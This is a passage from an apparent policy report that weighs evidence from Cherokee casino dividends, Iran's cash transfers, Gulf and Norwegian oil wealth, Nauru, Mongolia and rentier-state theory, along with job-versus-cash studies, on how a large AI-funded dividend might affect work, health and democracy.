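About half of the casino's profits go to members in equal shares, twice a year, whatever their income or work and wherever they live. The tribe spends the other half on its community. Each member's yearly payment rose from $500 at the start to around $9,000 by the mid-2000s, according to Costello, Erkanli and colleagues (2010), in *Association of Family Income Supplements in Adolescence*. The payment varies with the casino's profits, and was slightly more than $7,000 in 2012, according to *Eastern Cherokee gaming per capita payment was about $7K* (2012). The tribe issued its latest summer payment on 1 June 2026. Its chief auditor, Blankenship (2026), reported no significant problems with it but did not state the amount. In March the tribal council voted to give members a share of the tribe's revenue from cannabis sales, according to McKie (2026),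 in *Growing and growing*.

Parents receive only their own shares. The tribe holds each child's share in a trust until early adulthood. At $7,000 a year, 18 years of payments would total $126,000 before tax and investment returns, so young members can get a lottery-sized sum as well as a regular dividend.

The tribe has changed the rules for young adults several times. In the early years, members who had finished high school could start collecting their own money at 18, and everyone else had to wait until 21. The tribe later released the trust money in stages, at 18, 20, 22, 24 and 25. Since 8 April 2026, members can withdraw money once a year from the age of 18, or leave it in the account until they are 65. According to EBCI (2026), the tribe's summary of the new rules, 18- and 19-year-olds still need a high school diploma or equivalent and must complete an online finance course.

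The tribe seems to pay in stages to reduce the risk that an 18-year-old will spend a large sum quickly, but the summary does not give the reasons for the changes. The 2026 rules may even let some people spend the money sooner than the previous schedule, which ran until age 25. The tribe treats withdrawals of up to $60,000 a year as tax-free. If members under 25 can take that much every year, someone with $120,000 could empty the account by 19.

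### Behaviour, school and crime

The Great Smoky Mountains Study began in 1993 with 1,420 children from 11 counties. The children were aged 9, 11 and 13, and about 350 of them were Cherokee. Interviewers questioned each child and a parent every year until the child was 16, then interviewed the same children again as adults. Before the casino opened, the Cherokee families had an average income of about $23,000 a year, roughly $13,000 less than the other families. During the study, the payments raised their household income by about $3,500 a year, or 15%.

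Costello, Compton and colleagues reported the first major result in *Relationships between poverty and psychopathology* (2003), which grouped the Cherokee children by whether their families had escaped poverty. The payments lifted 14% of the families above the poverty line, according to Science News' *Poor Relations*. In those families, the children's average symptom score fell from 4.28 to 2.90, about the same as among children who had never been poor (*The public health effects of interventions similar to basic income*). Symptoms remained high among children who were still poor. The improvement was in conduct and oppositional disorders, which involve aggression, rule-breaking and defiance. Anxiety and depression did not improve.

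Only about 50 of the 350 children (14 per cent) were in families that left poverty, and those families were not a random sample. Families just below the poverty line needed the least money to cross it, and those with two Cherokee parents received twice as much as those with one. Such families may have differed from the ones that stayed poor in other ways that affected their children.

*How Does Household Income Affect Child Personality Traits and Behaviors?* (Akee, Copeland and colleagues, 2018) avoided this problem by including all the Cherokee children, whether or not their families had left poverty. The study compared how the two younger age groups changed once the payments began with how non-Cherokee children of the same ages changed. It also used the oldest group as a comparison, because those children were already past 16 when their families first received money.

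Behavioural symptoms fell by 0.23 standard deviations and emotional symptoms, such as anxiety and depression, by 0.37. Parents' answers suggested that their children had become more conscientious (0.21) and more agreeable (0.27), but also more neurotic, or prone to distress (0.26). Children who started with the most problems improved the most. Akee and colleagues found almost no effects when they ran similar comparisons on years before the payments and on children whose families received nothing, which makes it less likely that the two groups were diverging for other reasons.

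The 2003 paper found no improvement in anxiety and depression, while the 2018 paper, which studied the same children, found a larger reduction in these symptoms than in any others. The evidence on behaviour deserves more trust because both methods produced results in the same direction.

In *Parents' incomes and children's outcomes* (2010), Akee, Copeland and colleagues also reported that an extra $4,000 a year gave children from the poorest households about one more year of education by age 21 and reduced the chance of committing a minor crime at 16 or 17 by 22%. These estimates come largely from comparing the youngest children, whose families received payments for six years before the children turned 18, with the oldest, whose families received them for two.

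Part of the gain in schooling may have come from the diploma rule, which let members who graduated collect casino money up to three years earlier. This gave them a strong reason to stay in school regardless of whether their parents were better off. Akee and colleagues acknowledge that this makes the graduation result more like the effect of a conditional payment. A dividend without such a rule might do less for education.

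The crime figures come from court records rather than teenagers' own reports. But a 2008 draft of the paper by Akee and colleagues found no effect on arrests between 18 and 21. The reduction at 16 and 17 was largest among previously poor families, whereas the reduction in minor offences by age 21 came from families that had never been poor. With so few Cherokee children in each group, these differences could easily be due to chance.

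Parents did not noticeably cut back on work, and mothers may have moved slightly towards full-time jobs. But the survey recorded only whether people worked full-time, part-time or not at all, so it would have missed a fall of an hour or two a week, like the one in the OpenResearch trial. The casino was also hiring, which could have hidden some of the payments' effect, although the researchers found no dramatic rise in parents' employment after it opened.

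### What changed at home

In an earlier version of the personality paper, Akee, Simeonova and colleagues (2015) examined whether changes in family life could explain the findings. After the payments began, parents reported about 7.6 fewer arguments with their child over three months, relative to comparison families. They supervised their children more closely and were less likely to describe their relationship with their partner as poor. Children said they enjoyed more of the time they spent with their parents. Parents and children answered separately, so more cheerful reporting by parents cannot explain all of these changes.

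Parents' employment hardly changed, so more free time does not seem to be the reason. Marriage rates did not change either. Lower stress is a plausible reason, because money is a common cause of arguments, but the study provides only indirect evidence for it. Parents became less likely to report treatment by a mental health professional, which could mean they were less distressed or were avoiding treatment.

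The evidence for supervision, the favoured explanation in 2003, is weaker than it first appeared. According to the 2008 draft, supervision had been getting worse in Cherokee families compared with others before the casino opened, so some of the later improvement may have been a return to normal. Children's better behaviour could also have made homes calmer by giving parents less to argue about. A calmer home fits the data somewhat better than any other explanation, but the data cannot prove that it was what helped the children.

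### Age at first payment and adult life

If money helps children by improving life at home, those who were younger when it arrived should benefit more. Costello and colleagues tested this by comparing the three Cherokee age groups in early adulthood:

| Age in 1993 | Approximate age when payments began | Years of payments before 18 | Share with a psychiatric disorder in early adulthood |
|---|---|---|---|
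| 9 | 12 | 6 | 31% |
| 11 | 14 | 4 | 42% |
| 13 | 16 | 2 | 41% |

The youngest group also did better than non-Cherokee people of the same age, 37% of whom had a disorder. The difference was mainly in alcohol and cannabis abuse or dependence, with no clear effect on smoking, other drugs or emotional disorders. Costello and colleagues found that payments received in adulthood made no difference to mental health.

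The middle group received payments for two more years than the oldest but did no better, so the benefit did not rise steadily with time. There may be a threshold, perhaps because the money has to arrive before teenagers start drinking and taking drugs. Or the youngest group may have been healthier regardless of the payments.

The trust also complicates the comparison, because by the time they turned 18, the youngest had about six years of their own payments saved and the oldest had about two. Some of the youngest group's advantage could come from starting adult life with more money, and not from their parents' income. That money cannot explain the improvements in behaviour before 18, when the trust was still closed.

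The youngest children in the study were about 12 when the payments began, so it provides little evidence about the effects of money in early childhood. The Baby's First Years payments, which families received during that period of a child's life, produced no clear gains.

The differences were much larger when the participants were older. *Long-term Outcomes of Childhood Family Income Supplements on Adult Functioning* (Copeland, Tong and colleagues, 2022) used interviews at ages 25 and 30 with 1,266 people, 320 of them Cherokee. After adjusting for childhood differences, it found that the Cherokee participants had about a third as many symptoms of anxiety as the others (95% confidence interval 25% to 44%) and about half as many symptoms of depression and of cannabis problems. They also had better physical health and finances and fewer risky or illegal behaviours, but their friendships and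 family relationships were no better.

It is hard to believe that a few thousand dollars a year in adolescence removed two-thirds of adult anxiety symptoms. The benefits also changed with age. At 21, there was a benefit for alcohol and cannabis problems but none for emotional disorders. By 30, the largest benefit was for anxiety, and there was no difference in alcohol problems. Copeland and colleagues suggest that the payments helped people with whatever challenge was most important at each age. That could be true, but the same explanation would fit almost any pattern.

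They also considered whether the tribe's spending on health care, education and housing, or the stronger local economy, could explain the results. Their main reply is that the benefits were larger for people whose families had received more money, either for longer or because both parents were Cherokee. But these calculations count non-Cherokee participants as having received zero years of payments, so a gap between the two groups would produce much of the same trend even if the amount of money made no difference among the Cherokee. Children with two Cherokee parents at home may also have benefited simply from having two parents at home.

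### Accidents and weight

The payments also seem to have done some harm. Bruckner and colleagues (2011), in *Positive income shocks and accidental deaths among Cherokee Indians*, reported more accidental deaths in months with large payments. They had expected this, because sudden cash may lead people to take more risks. The Eastern Band is small and has few accidental deaths in any one month, so the size of the effect is uncertain. Steedle and colleagues found no such rise in Alaska, but the Cherokee payments were often larger, and the recipients were poorer.

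Akee, Simeonova and colleagues (2010), in *Does More Money Make You Fat?*, found that body mass index, a measure of weight relative to height, rose among children from poorer families and did not change among those from richer ones. Some of the children also grew taller, by almost 4 centimetres for each extra $4,000 a year per adult, which suggests that they were better nourished. But adolescents from the worst-off households gained weight but not height, and the effects lasted into young adulthood.

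*Casino Ownership and Health-Related Community Resources Among Native American Tribes in California* cites research that links tribal casinos in California to less childhood obesity. That research compares whole communities, so it cannot separate the effect of casino payments to members from the effects of new jobs, clinics or sports facilities.

### One nation, and nations that pay far more

Nearly all the findings on children in the many papers about the Eastern Band come from the same 350 or so people, so the papers do not independently confirm one another. If those children did well for some other reason, every paper would show it. The researchers can rule out some other reasons, such as the tribe's large building projects and new programmes, because these did not start until 2001 or 2002, when most of the children had grown up. But every recipient was Cherokee and no one in the comparison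 group received payments, so anything else that changed only for the Cherokee could look like an effect of the money.

Self-government is one possible explanation. Members own the casino together and elect the council that decides how to share its profits. A community that goes from widespread poverty to running a successful business may become more confident and close-knit, which could help children whether or not their parents receive cash. A cheque from a federal fund that owns shares in distant technology companies might not have the same effect.

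Some Native American nations pay their members well above the cost of living, which makes them the closest existing example of a small society with a high unearned income. There is very little evidence on how such payments affect work, addiction or family life. Most of the research covers all tribal casinos, including many that pay members little or nothing. *Economic Development, Unearned Income and Mortality* uses Medicare records from 1999 to 2018 and finds that casinos reduced deaths among Native American men. Medicare mainly covers people over 65, and the estimate combines the effects of economic growth with those of cash payments.

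In interviews for *Impacts of casinos on key pathways to health*, members of Native American nations in California said the payments made it easier for them and their children to live healthily, though they also described harms from the casinos. Interviews can show what people value about the money, but not how they would have lived without it.

According to the William T. Grant Foundation, Akee and colleagues plan to link census and tax records for Native American children across the country, and compare those whose families received casino payments at different times with those whose families did not. The project would cover far more people than the North Carolina study and measure their earnings as young adults. If it includes enough families from the highest-paying nations, it could also provide the first good evidence on whether children who grow up expecting a large income for life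 still choose to work.

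## Countries that live on resource income

Lottery winners, trial participants and Alaskans all lived in economies that ran mainly on wages. In countries with large resource incomes, unearned money has supported much of a whole society, as a very large AI surplus might. The effects of that money are hard to isolate because the government that collects it also runs the courts, the schools and the police. If an oil state does badly, it is hard to tell whether oil money corrupted the government or the government was already bad and wasted the money.

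These cases are still enough to test Vice President Vance's claim about redistribution and stability. Norway, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates have shared oil and gas income for about half a century without collapsing.

### Iran: cash in place of cheap fuel

In December 2010, Iran began paying nearly all its residents 455,000 rials a month, then worth about $45. The money compensated them for the loss of cheap fuel and bread. Petrol had cost 10 US cents a litre, and officials estimated that price subsidies cost more than $100 billion a year, with 70% of the benefit going to the 30% of people who consumed the most. The government raised energy and bread prices two- to ninefold on the day it released the cash.

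Iran's government originally planned to exclude the richest 30% from the payments and asked households to declare their incomes and assets. So many people objected to how officials had classified them that the government dropped the exclusion and paid everyone (Karshenas and Tabatabai, 2019, *Universal Basic Income by Default*).

Iran's payments came to 28% of household income for a median-income family of four in the first three months. In 2011 they equalled about 80% of spending in the poorest tenth of rural households and 5% in the richest tenth of urban ones. The programme cost 6.1% of the country's output. The same share of US output would pay every American about $5,500 a year, more than five times the estimate for the Sanders fund.

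*Cash transfers and labor supply* (Salehi-Isfahani and Mostafavi-Dehzooei, 2018) found that Iran's cash payments led to no fall in hours or labour-market participation, and to some increase among women and self-employed men. Critics had said the poor would stop working. The study first compared people by how much the payment added to their income, since the poor should have cut back more if the cash discouraged work. After higher energy bills, the payment was worth 44.3% of income to the poorest fifth and 3.2% to the richest, according to the International Growth Centre's *Do cash transfers make the poor work less?* (2018). The study also compared the roughly 30% of households that registered late with the rest, who got their first payment three months earlier.

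Mostafavi Dehzooei's *Cash transfers and labor supply*, an earlier version of the study, found that men aged 30 to 64 worked about 26 minutes more a week when the payment was worth 10 percentage points more of their family's spending. The late-registration comparison suggested an increase of 1.3 hours a week, but its 95% confidence interval runs from about −3 to +5.6 hours, so it cannot rule out a substantial fall. Young wage earners worked nine fewer hours a week in that comparison, perhaps because more of them were studying, but the first comparison found no fall for them.

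The evidence is good enough to conclude that poor Iranians did not give up work in large numbers, but it is much weaker on lasting effects. Late registrants could expect the same payment within months, so comparing them with early registrants mostly measures the effect of receiving the cash a little sooner. Tighter sanctions also hurt Iran's economy during 2011, and the first comparison is valid only if they affected rich and poor workers alike.

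Mostafavi-Dehzooei, Salehi-Isfahani and Heshmatpour found in *Cash Transfers and Consumption of the Poor* that the payments also helped poor households eat more food rich in protein and vitamins. Enami and Lustig (2018) cite studies in *Inflation and the Erosion of the Poverty Reduction Impact* in which the reform's direct effect was to cut the poverty rate from 22.5% to 10.6%.

Inflation then undid much of this, because the government never raised the 455,000-rial payment in line with prices. Prices in Iranian cities rose 3.3-fold between 2010 and 2017, so the payment ended up buying 30% of what it had at the start. Enami and Lustig estimate that the payment's effect on poverty shrank by about 40% within five years.

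The payments may have caused a little of that inflation. The law implied a payment of about $17 a month, but the government paid nearly three times that, and the office in charge covered a shortfall equal to 1.6% of output with money from the central bank. Yet monthly inflation jumped when fuel prices rose, then fell back within the first year. Annual inflation passed 40% only in 2012–13, after sanctions had tightened, the currency had collapsed and the central bank had lent the government more for other purposes. Karshenas and Tabatabai conclude that properly funded payments need not be inflationary, which fits the Kenyan evidence.

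Iranian politicians found the programme very hard to cut openly. In 2016 parliament voted to remove about 24 million people from it, but the government removed only 5 million and had to reinstate 1.5 million. President Hassan Rouhani tried to end the payments in the 2018 budget, and parliament overturned the decision. It was easier to leave the sum unchanged while prices rose, which reduced its value without a vote.

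Later governments kept replacing the scheme. In 2022 President Ebrahim Raisi dropped the richest tenth and raised the payment to about $14 a month for the poorest 30% and $11 for the rest. By April 2025 those sums were worth $5 and less than $4 (Sinaiee's *As economy struggles, Pezeshkian eyes reining in cash handouts* (2025)). In January 2026, after a week of protests, the government promised every citizen store credit worth about $7 a month for four months (Asharq Al-Awsat's *Iranians to Receive Monthly Payment Amid Economic Woes, Protests*). It paid for this by ending import subsidies of about $10 billion a year, again replacing cheap goods with a payment, and the protests continued (Washington Examiner's *Iran rolls out $7 payments to quell affordability protests* (2026)).

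In August 2026, six months into the war with the United States and Israel, a dollar cost 2.02 million rials (The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Iran's rial currency hits new record low* (2026)). At that rate, the original 455,000 rials was worth about 23 cents.

### The Gulf monarchies: jobs for citizens

Citizens of the Gulf monarchies receive much of their oil wealth as government salaries. Official statistics put 83.5% of working citizens in government jobs and 14.2% in private ones, according to the Oman Observer's *GCC workforce reaches 31.8 million*. The political economist Steffen Hertog puts the public share lower, at about two-thirds, in The New Arab's *The case for an Arabian Universal Basic Income*. Migrants do most of the private work:

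| | Migrants' share of private jobs, 2016 | 2024 | Citizens in private jobs, 2016 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qatar | 99.4% | 99.4% | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Kuwait | 95.5% | 95.8% | 71,000 | 74,000 |
| Saudi Arabia | 83.5% | 79.7% | 1.7 million | 2.4 million |
| Oman | 87.1% | 78.0% | 223,000 | 405,000 |

The figures come from Gulf Labour Markets and Migration's *GCC*. Part of Oman's change may reflect a new way of counting workers from 2020.

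The way resource money reaches rich citizens explains their work choices better than a refusal to work does. Suppose a graduate can earn $3,000 a month in a ministry or $2,000 in a private firm with longer hours. Even a graduate who likes working will wait for a ministry job. The firm can hire a migrant for less, and the migrant often cannot easily change employer. These incentives can keep citizens out of private firms even without an income effect. Mostafavi Dehzooei notes that some Gulf citizens also receive cash from the state and that little is known about how it affects their work.

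Kuwaiti government salaries both pay for work and share out oil money. Hertog (2020), in *Reforming wealth distribution in Kuwait*, argues for separating the two. Every adult citizen would receive the same cash grant, funded by spending less on energy subsidies and public hiring, and people who left government jobs would keep it. Graduates would then have less reason to wait for a government job. Hertog also notes that the present system gives more to richer households because they use more energy. No Gulf state has tried the plan.

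Gulf governments have pushed citizens towards private employers. Saudi Arabia requires firms to employ a certain number of Saudis and has tied those targets to the wages the firms pay, while Kuwait offers incentives to citizens who move to the private sector, according to Khaleej Times' *Gulf job market adds 7 million workers*. The number of Saudis in private jobs rose by more than 40% between 2016 and 2024, but the number of Kuwaitis in such jobs barely changed. Across the region, the number of employed female citizens rose from 1.7 million in 2020 to 2.2 million in 2025, according to TradeArabia. Oil income does not seem to have destroyed the wish to work, since a change of rules brought so many people into jobs so quickly. The IMF still lists the gap between public and private pay among the problems to fix.

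In Fair Observer's *From Minneapolis to Kuwait*, Bryn Barnard describes Kuwait as having something close to a universal basic income, and as a warning for an age of AI job losses. The comparison is weak on one point, because a payment that a Kuwaiti gets only by holding a government post is not unconditional. Most working citizens hold jobs that the state created for them. But migrants do fill the role in Kuwait's economy that AI might fill elsewhere, doing nearly all the private-sector work while a smaller group lives on the proceeds.

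Barnard's other warning, about citizenship, is harder to dismiss, because each new citizen reduces everyone else's share and so gives people who already qualify a reason to keep others out. Kuwait has revoked the citizenship of tens of thousands of people since 2024, though the government says it is correcting fraud and irregularities. Any country that paid a large dividend would have to decide whether immigrants qualify, and after how long. Alaska requires about a year's residence, but its payment is small.

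### Norway: a fund without a dividend

Norway puts its government's oil and gas revenue into a fund that invests abroad. Since 2001, governments have aimed to spend no more than the fund's expected return after inflation. They estimated that return at 4% a year until 2017 and have estimated it at 3% since. They can spend more in a recession and should spend less in a boom. Three per cent of the fund's $2.1 trillion is about $63 billion, or $11,000 per resident. That is close to the $12,000 a year that OpenResearch paid, but Norwegians receive it as public services, pensions and lower taxes.

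Investing abroad also protects other industries. When a country spends a sudden inflow of foreign money at home, its currency and wages tend to rise, and its other exporters lose customers. Economists call this Dutch disease. A US fund that held shares in American AI companies would not provide this protection.

Work did not collapse in Norway, where about 80% of people aged 20 to 64 have a job, one of the higher rates in the world. Norwegian workers average about 1,400 hours a year, compared with roughly 1,800 in the United States, but hours are similar in Denmark, which has far less oil, and Sweden, which has none. Norway has unusually high sickness absence, and about one in ten people of working age receives a disability benefit. In a 2025 bestseller whose title means "The country that became too rich", the economist Martin Bech Holte blamed oil money for these problems, and for wasteful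 public spending and slow productivity growth. Oil may have made reform less urgent, but Norway also replaces a sick employee's full wage from the first day, which would encourage absence in any country.

Norway is weak evidence about cash payments, because its oil fund does not give residents an income they could live on without working. It is better evidence about how governments manage resource wealth. Norwegians had a well-established democracy and a competent civil service before they found oil in 1969, and they still pay high taxes. The Hoover Institution, a US policy institute, says the fund is widely regarded as the best governed in the world, but notes that Norwegians still argue about which companies it should exclude and how it should vote its shares.

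### Nauru: bad investments and poor health

Nauru, a Pacific island of 21 square kilometres, took control of its phosphate mines soon after independence in 1968. For a time its few thousand citizens had one of the highest average incomes in the world. They paid no income tax, the government employed most of those who worked, and migrants did much of the mining. Landowners received royalties, and a trust invested part of the revenue for when the phosphate ran out.

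By about 1990 Nauru's phosphate trust held more than a billion Australian dollars, over A$100,000 per resident. Much of it then disappeared through bad investments, fraud and borrowing. The government ran an airline with several jets, bought hotels and office towers overseas, and backed a London musical about Leonardo da Vinci that closed within weeks. It kept spending as phosphate income fell, and in 2004 creditors seized its properties in Australia. Nauru has since relied heavily on aid and on payments from Australia for holding asylum seekers.

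The trust failed mainly because a handful of politicians and advisers controlled it with little outside scrutiny, and because the government treated income from a shrinking deposit as permanent. Generous spending made this worse by encouraging the government to borrow when the money ran short. Payments to citizens were not the main cause. If the trust had earned 3% after inflation and spent only that, it could have paid each resident about A$3,000 a year indefinitely.

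Wealth is a more likely cause of Nauru's poor health. Paul Zimmet and co-authors surveyed the island in the mid-1970s, when it was rich, and found that about a third of adults had diabetes, one of the highest rates ever recorded. Islanders could afford imported food and cars and no longer needed to fish or farm. But mining had also ruined most of the land, and Tonga, Samoa and the Cook Islands later developed very high rates of obesity and diabetes without phosphate wealth. Money probably made Nauruans ill earlier than their neighbours, but changes in diet did similar damage across almost the whole region. A country that already has cheap food and cars is unlikely to see the same jump in disease.

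### Governments that do not need taxes

In 1987 the economist Hazem Beblawi and the political scientist Giacomo Luciani developed the theory of the rentier state, a government that lives mainly on rent from abroad. A government that depends on taxes needs a productive population and has to bargain with it. Oil revenue lets a government hand out money and ask for little in return. Beblawi thought such states produce a "rentier mentality", in which people stop seeing income as a reward for work.

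In 2001, Michael Ross compared many countries and found that those with more oil tended to be less democratic. Oil revenue allows low taxes, which reduce the demand for a say in government. It also pays for police, soldiers, and generous spending that buys off opponents. In a 2013 review, *The Politics of the Resource Curse*, Ross found robust evidence that petroleum makes authoritarian governments last longer and increases some types of corruption.

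In *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2008), Haber and Menaldo objected that comparisons between countries attribute older political differences to oil. Saudi Arabia, for example, already had an absolute monarch before it had oil, so oil doesn't explain why it differs from Denmark in that respect. A weak government may also drive out other industries, leaving the country dependent on oil. Haber and Menaldo therefore compared each country with itself as its resource income rose and fell, and found no sign that resources undermined democracy. The version published in 2011 made the same criticism of earlier studies.

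In *The Big Oil Change*, Andersen and Ross reanalysed the same data, which run from 1800 to 2006. They report that Haber and Menaldo may be right about the years before the 1970s, but that oil has clearly hindered transitions to democracy since about 1980. Foreign companies took most of the profit until governments seized control of their oil industries in the 1970s. This explanation is plausible because the theory is about money that governments control. However, Andersen and Ross proposed it after seeing the earlier result, and the period since 1980 is short for studying events as rare as regime changes.

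If the research on resource income and democracy is right, who collects the AI surplus matters a great deal. As long as the profits belong to private companies, the government still depends on taxpayers. A fund that gave the government half the shares in those companies would move it closer to the position of an oil state. However, this research is mostly about whether dictatorships become democracies. There is much less evidence that resource income turns an established democracy into a dictatorship, and in Norway it clearly did not.

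### The intelligence curse

*The Intelligence Curse* (Drago and Laine, 2025) applies the theory to AI. Governments and companies pay for schools, health care and roads partly because they profit from productive people. If AI replaces most human labour, governments and companies will get their income from machines and little return from spending on people. People will also lose bargaining power, since a strike achieves nothing when nobody needs the strikers. Oil states still need some workers and soldiers, but a state with capable enough AI might need neither.

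Voters in a democracy could demand a share. Drago and Laine think that laws and institutions would help but would not last if the power behind them faded. On their website, The Intelligence Curse, they write that "institutional solutions alone won't be stable". Norway does not settle the matter, because its government has always needed its people to work and pay tax, and no democracy has yet gone without both.

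The Gulf monarchies are a partial counterexample. Their rulers need little tax revenue or private-sector work from citizens, yet provide them with health care, education and well-paid jobs, partly to prevent unrest. They have also relied less on political repression than the rulers of the more populous Arab oil states. But citizens have little power over what they get, and the migrants who do most of the work receive far less. The Gulf experience suggests that people can live comfortably for decades in a state that does not need them economically, but at their rulers' discretion.

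Another reply is that AI differs from oil. The Hoover Institution argues that AI's value depends on continued innovation by private firms in competitive markets, so a government that took too much would shrink the income it draws on. This limits what a government can take from AI companies, but it gives ordinary citizens no extra bargaining power unless the companies still need them as workers or customers.

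Drago and Laine propose spreading decentralised technology that keeps people economically useful, so that their influence doesn't depend on anyone's goodwill. Critics find it hard to name technology that would still do this once AI can do almost any job better and more cheaply than people can. If the critics are right, people would need ownership or legal rights that a later government could not easily take away.

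### Paying citizens first

One proposed remedy for the rentier state is to give resource revenue directly to citizens and then tax some of it back. Suppose a country earns $1,000 of oil rent per person and its government needs $600 of it for public services. The government could keep the $600 and pay out $400, or it could pay out $1,000 and collect $600 in tax. Its budget is the same either way, but under the second option people see $600 leave their accounts and have a reason to ask what they get for it. If the tax rises with income, the poor also keep more than $400.

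The Center for Global Development, a Washington think tank, promoted this idea as "oil to cash". Larry Diamond and Jack Mosbacher, who supported it in 2013, rejected the Gulf states as a test because rulers there receive the money first and hand it out in ways that strengthen their rule. Laura Paler's 2013 experiment in an Indonesian district offers some support for the tax half of the plan. People led to think about paying taxes did more to monitor the local government than people led to think about windfall revenue. But when people had enough information about spending, they also cared about the misuse of windfalls, so publishing clear accounts might achieve part of the same effect.

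No country has both paid its resource income out to citizens and taxed part of it back. Alaska comes close to the first step, but it abolished its income tax and takes none of the money back. The policy also requires a government to be willing to give up control of the money, and the governments that have managed it worst are the least likely to do so. People who distrust the state may also see the tax as a broken promise.

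Mongolia tried to share its mining income, but politicians promised the money before they had it. The country began paying an allowance for every child in 2006. In the 2008 election, parties competed by promising larger payments to everyone. Mineral prices then collapsed, and Mongolia took an emergency loan from the International Monetary Fund on condition that it end universal payments. According to Development Pathways, the government instead persuaded mining companies to pay royalties in advance and used the money to pay all citizens, starting with 120,000 tugriks (about $89) each in 2010.

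By 2012 the fund behind Mongolia's payments was spending up to 18% of government revenue, about twice what it received from mining, according to the Natural Resource Governance Institute's *Mining Lessons From Mongolia's Many Revenue-Sharing Experiments*. The economy was then growing by almost 14% a year, so the deficit came from overspending in a boom. After the 2012 election, a new government again limited the payments to children, at 20,000 tugriks a month.

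Devpolicy Blog's *Resources to cash* (2015) reports that Mongolia's cash payments had significantly reduced poverty and inequality, and attributes the scheme's end to poor design and implementation. Mongolia later set up a sovereign wealth fund whose savings arm receives 34% of the dividends from state-owned mining companies, according to the Open Society Forum. Linking the cash payments to money already received, as the fund does for savings, would have prevented the deficit, but it would also have made each year's payment rise and fall with the price of copper and coal.

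## Whether money replaces what a job provides

People in most of the cash studies could keep their jobs when the money arrived. Lottery winners who quit chose to, and OpenResearch recipients who worked less spent much of the extra time on leisure. An AI dividend may instead go to people whose jobs have disappeared. They would feel the effects of losing work as well as the effects of the money, and the cash trials measure only the effects of the money. Dario Amodei's view that policy can replace income but not purpose is a claim about the effects of losing work.

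### The same pay with and without a job

Hussam, Kelley and colleagues (2022), in *The Psychosocial Value of Employment*, compared a job with an equal amount of cash. They recruited 745 Rohingya refugees who had fled Myanmar for camps in Bangladesh, where the law bars them from formal work. Only 11% had worked in the previous month, and 78% had symptoms of depression. The researchers randomly assigned blocks of the camps to three groups for eight weeks:

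| Group | Blocks | Average weekly pay | What participants did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work | 83 | 450 taka (about $5.30) | A job about three days a week, and a short weekly survey |
| Cash | 33 | 450 taka | The weekly survey |
| Comparison | 33 | 50 taka | The weekly survey |

The pay was enough to at least double a refugee's weekly consumption. Workers walked around their block four times a day and ticked pictures to record what 15 neighbours were doing. This took about two and a half hours per working day. The researchers told the workers that aid organisations would use the information to plan services.

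Work improved mental health far more than cash did. On an index of depression, stress, life satisfaction, self-worth and similar measures, workers scored 0.21 units higher than the comparison group, and cash recipients 0.06 units higher. The cash result could be due to chance, although recipients' life satisfaction clearly rose. Workers also reported fewer days of illness and did better on memory and arithmetic tests, whose scores are hard to fake to please an interviewer.

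At the end of the study, the researchers offered the workers one more week at various wages. About 70% were willing to work for nothing. About 55% preferred unpaid work to receiving 200 taka, roughly their average savings, for answering a short survey. The paper's abstract gives a single figure of 66%. Some may have hoped that working would lead to another job, but certificates that could have helped them find one did not improve their wellbeing further.

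Having a timetable does not seem to explain the benefit, since giving some workers a calendar of their shifts in advance made no difference. Workers did not talk to many more people either. The clearest change was in how valuable they felt to their families. Men rated themselves higher when they worked and lower when they received only cash, while women rated themselves higher in both cases. This difference is less certain than the main result, but it suggests that the job restored men's role as breadwinners.

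The job was light, the employer was kind and the refugees had little else to do, so a tiring job in a rich country might help people much less. Participants also knew about all three groups, and some cash recipients may have been disappointed not to get a job. But seven or eight hours of work a week produced the whole benefit, so people may not need full-time jobs to get much of what work provides.

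### Marienthal in 1930 and 2020

The idea that a job provides more than pay owes much to a study of Marienthal, an Austrian village where nearly everyone depended on one factory. Marie Jahoda, Paul Lazarsfeld and Hans Zeisel studied the residents after the factory closed during the Great Depression, and published their findings in 1933. They classed the residents as unbroken, resigned, desperate or apathetic. People had far more free time but borrowed about half as many library books as before. One woman said she wanted her factory job back, and "not only for the money".

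Jahoda later argued that employment gives people a structure for the day, contact with others, a shared purpose, recognition and regular activity. The 1933 study could not separate the effects of losing these things from the effects of poverty, because the families had also lost most of their income. It also had no comparison group.

In October 2020, Austria's public employment service began a job guarantee in Marienthal, offering work to every resident of the municipality who had been unemployed for at least nine months. Kasy and Lehner (2025), in *Employing the unemployed of Marienthal*, matched 62 people into similar pairs and randomly chose which member of each pair would start four months earlier. Some joined private firms with a wage subsidy, but most worked for a new social enterprise that looked after gardens, restored furniture and helped elderly residents. The jobs paid at least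 the minimum wage for the occupation, around 1,500 euros a month for full-time work. Participants could refuse without losing their benefits, but everyone who received an offer after the initial training accepted it.

A few months later, the early starters scored 0.68 on a scale from 0 to 1 that measures the benefits Jahoda described, compared with 0.57 for those still waiting. General wellbeing was also higher, at 0.73 compared with 0.58. Anxiety and depression did not clearly improve, but only 42 people answered those questions, too few to rule out a moderate effect. A year later, participants still scored higher than similar unemployed people in other towns, though only about a third of that comparison group answered the survey.

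Unlike the refugees, the Austrian workers also had more money than the people they were compared with, about 1,280 euros a month instead of 890. Financial strain is one of the six parts of the scale and accounts for about 30% of the improvement. Kasy and Lehner think the extra 390 euros is unlikely to explain the rest. They may be right, but cash alone produced large gains in wellbeing in the German basic income trial. The Austrian results are therefore weaker evidence about work itself than the results of the refugee trial.

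The guarantee raised public spending on each long-term unemployed person by 28%, to 1,092 euros a month, and did not noticeably reduce other employment. Finding useful work for a few dozen people is much easier than finding it for a large part of the workforce, especially if AI could do most of the tasks.

### Job loss and early death

Getting a job after a long time without one may not be the exact reverse of losing one. Studies of job loss must also account for ill people being more likely to be out of work. In a British study cited in *Health and mass unemployment events*, workers who stayed unemployed after redundancy saw their doctors 57% more often than those who found new jobs, but poor health may have kept some of the unemployed workers from being hired. Researchers therefore study mass layoffs and plant closures, which seldom depend on one worker's health.

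*Job Displacement and Mortality* (Sullivan and von Wachter, 2009) followed men in Pennsylvania who lost their jobs in the early and mid-1980s, when their firms shrank by 30% or more. The men had all worked for the same employer for at least six years. In the year after the layoff, their death rate was 50% to 100% higher than expected. Twenty years later, it was still 10% to 15% higher. If that increase lasted for life, men laid off at 40 would die one to one and a half years earlier on average.

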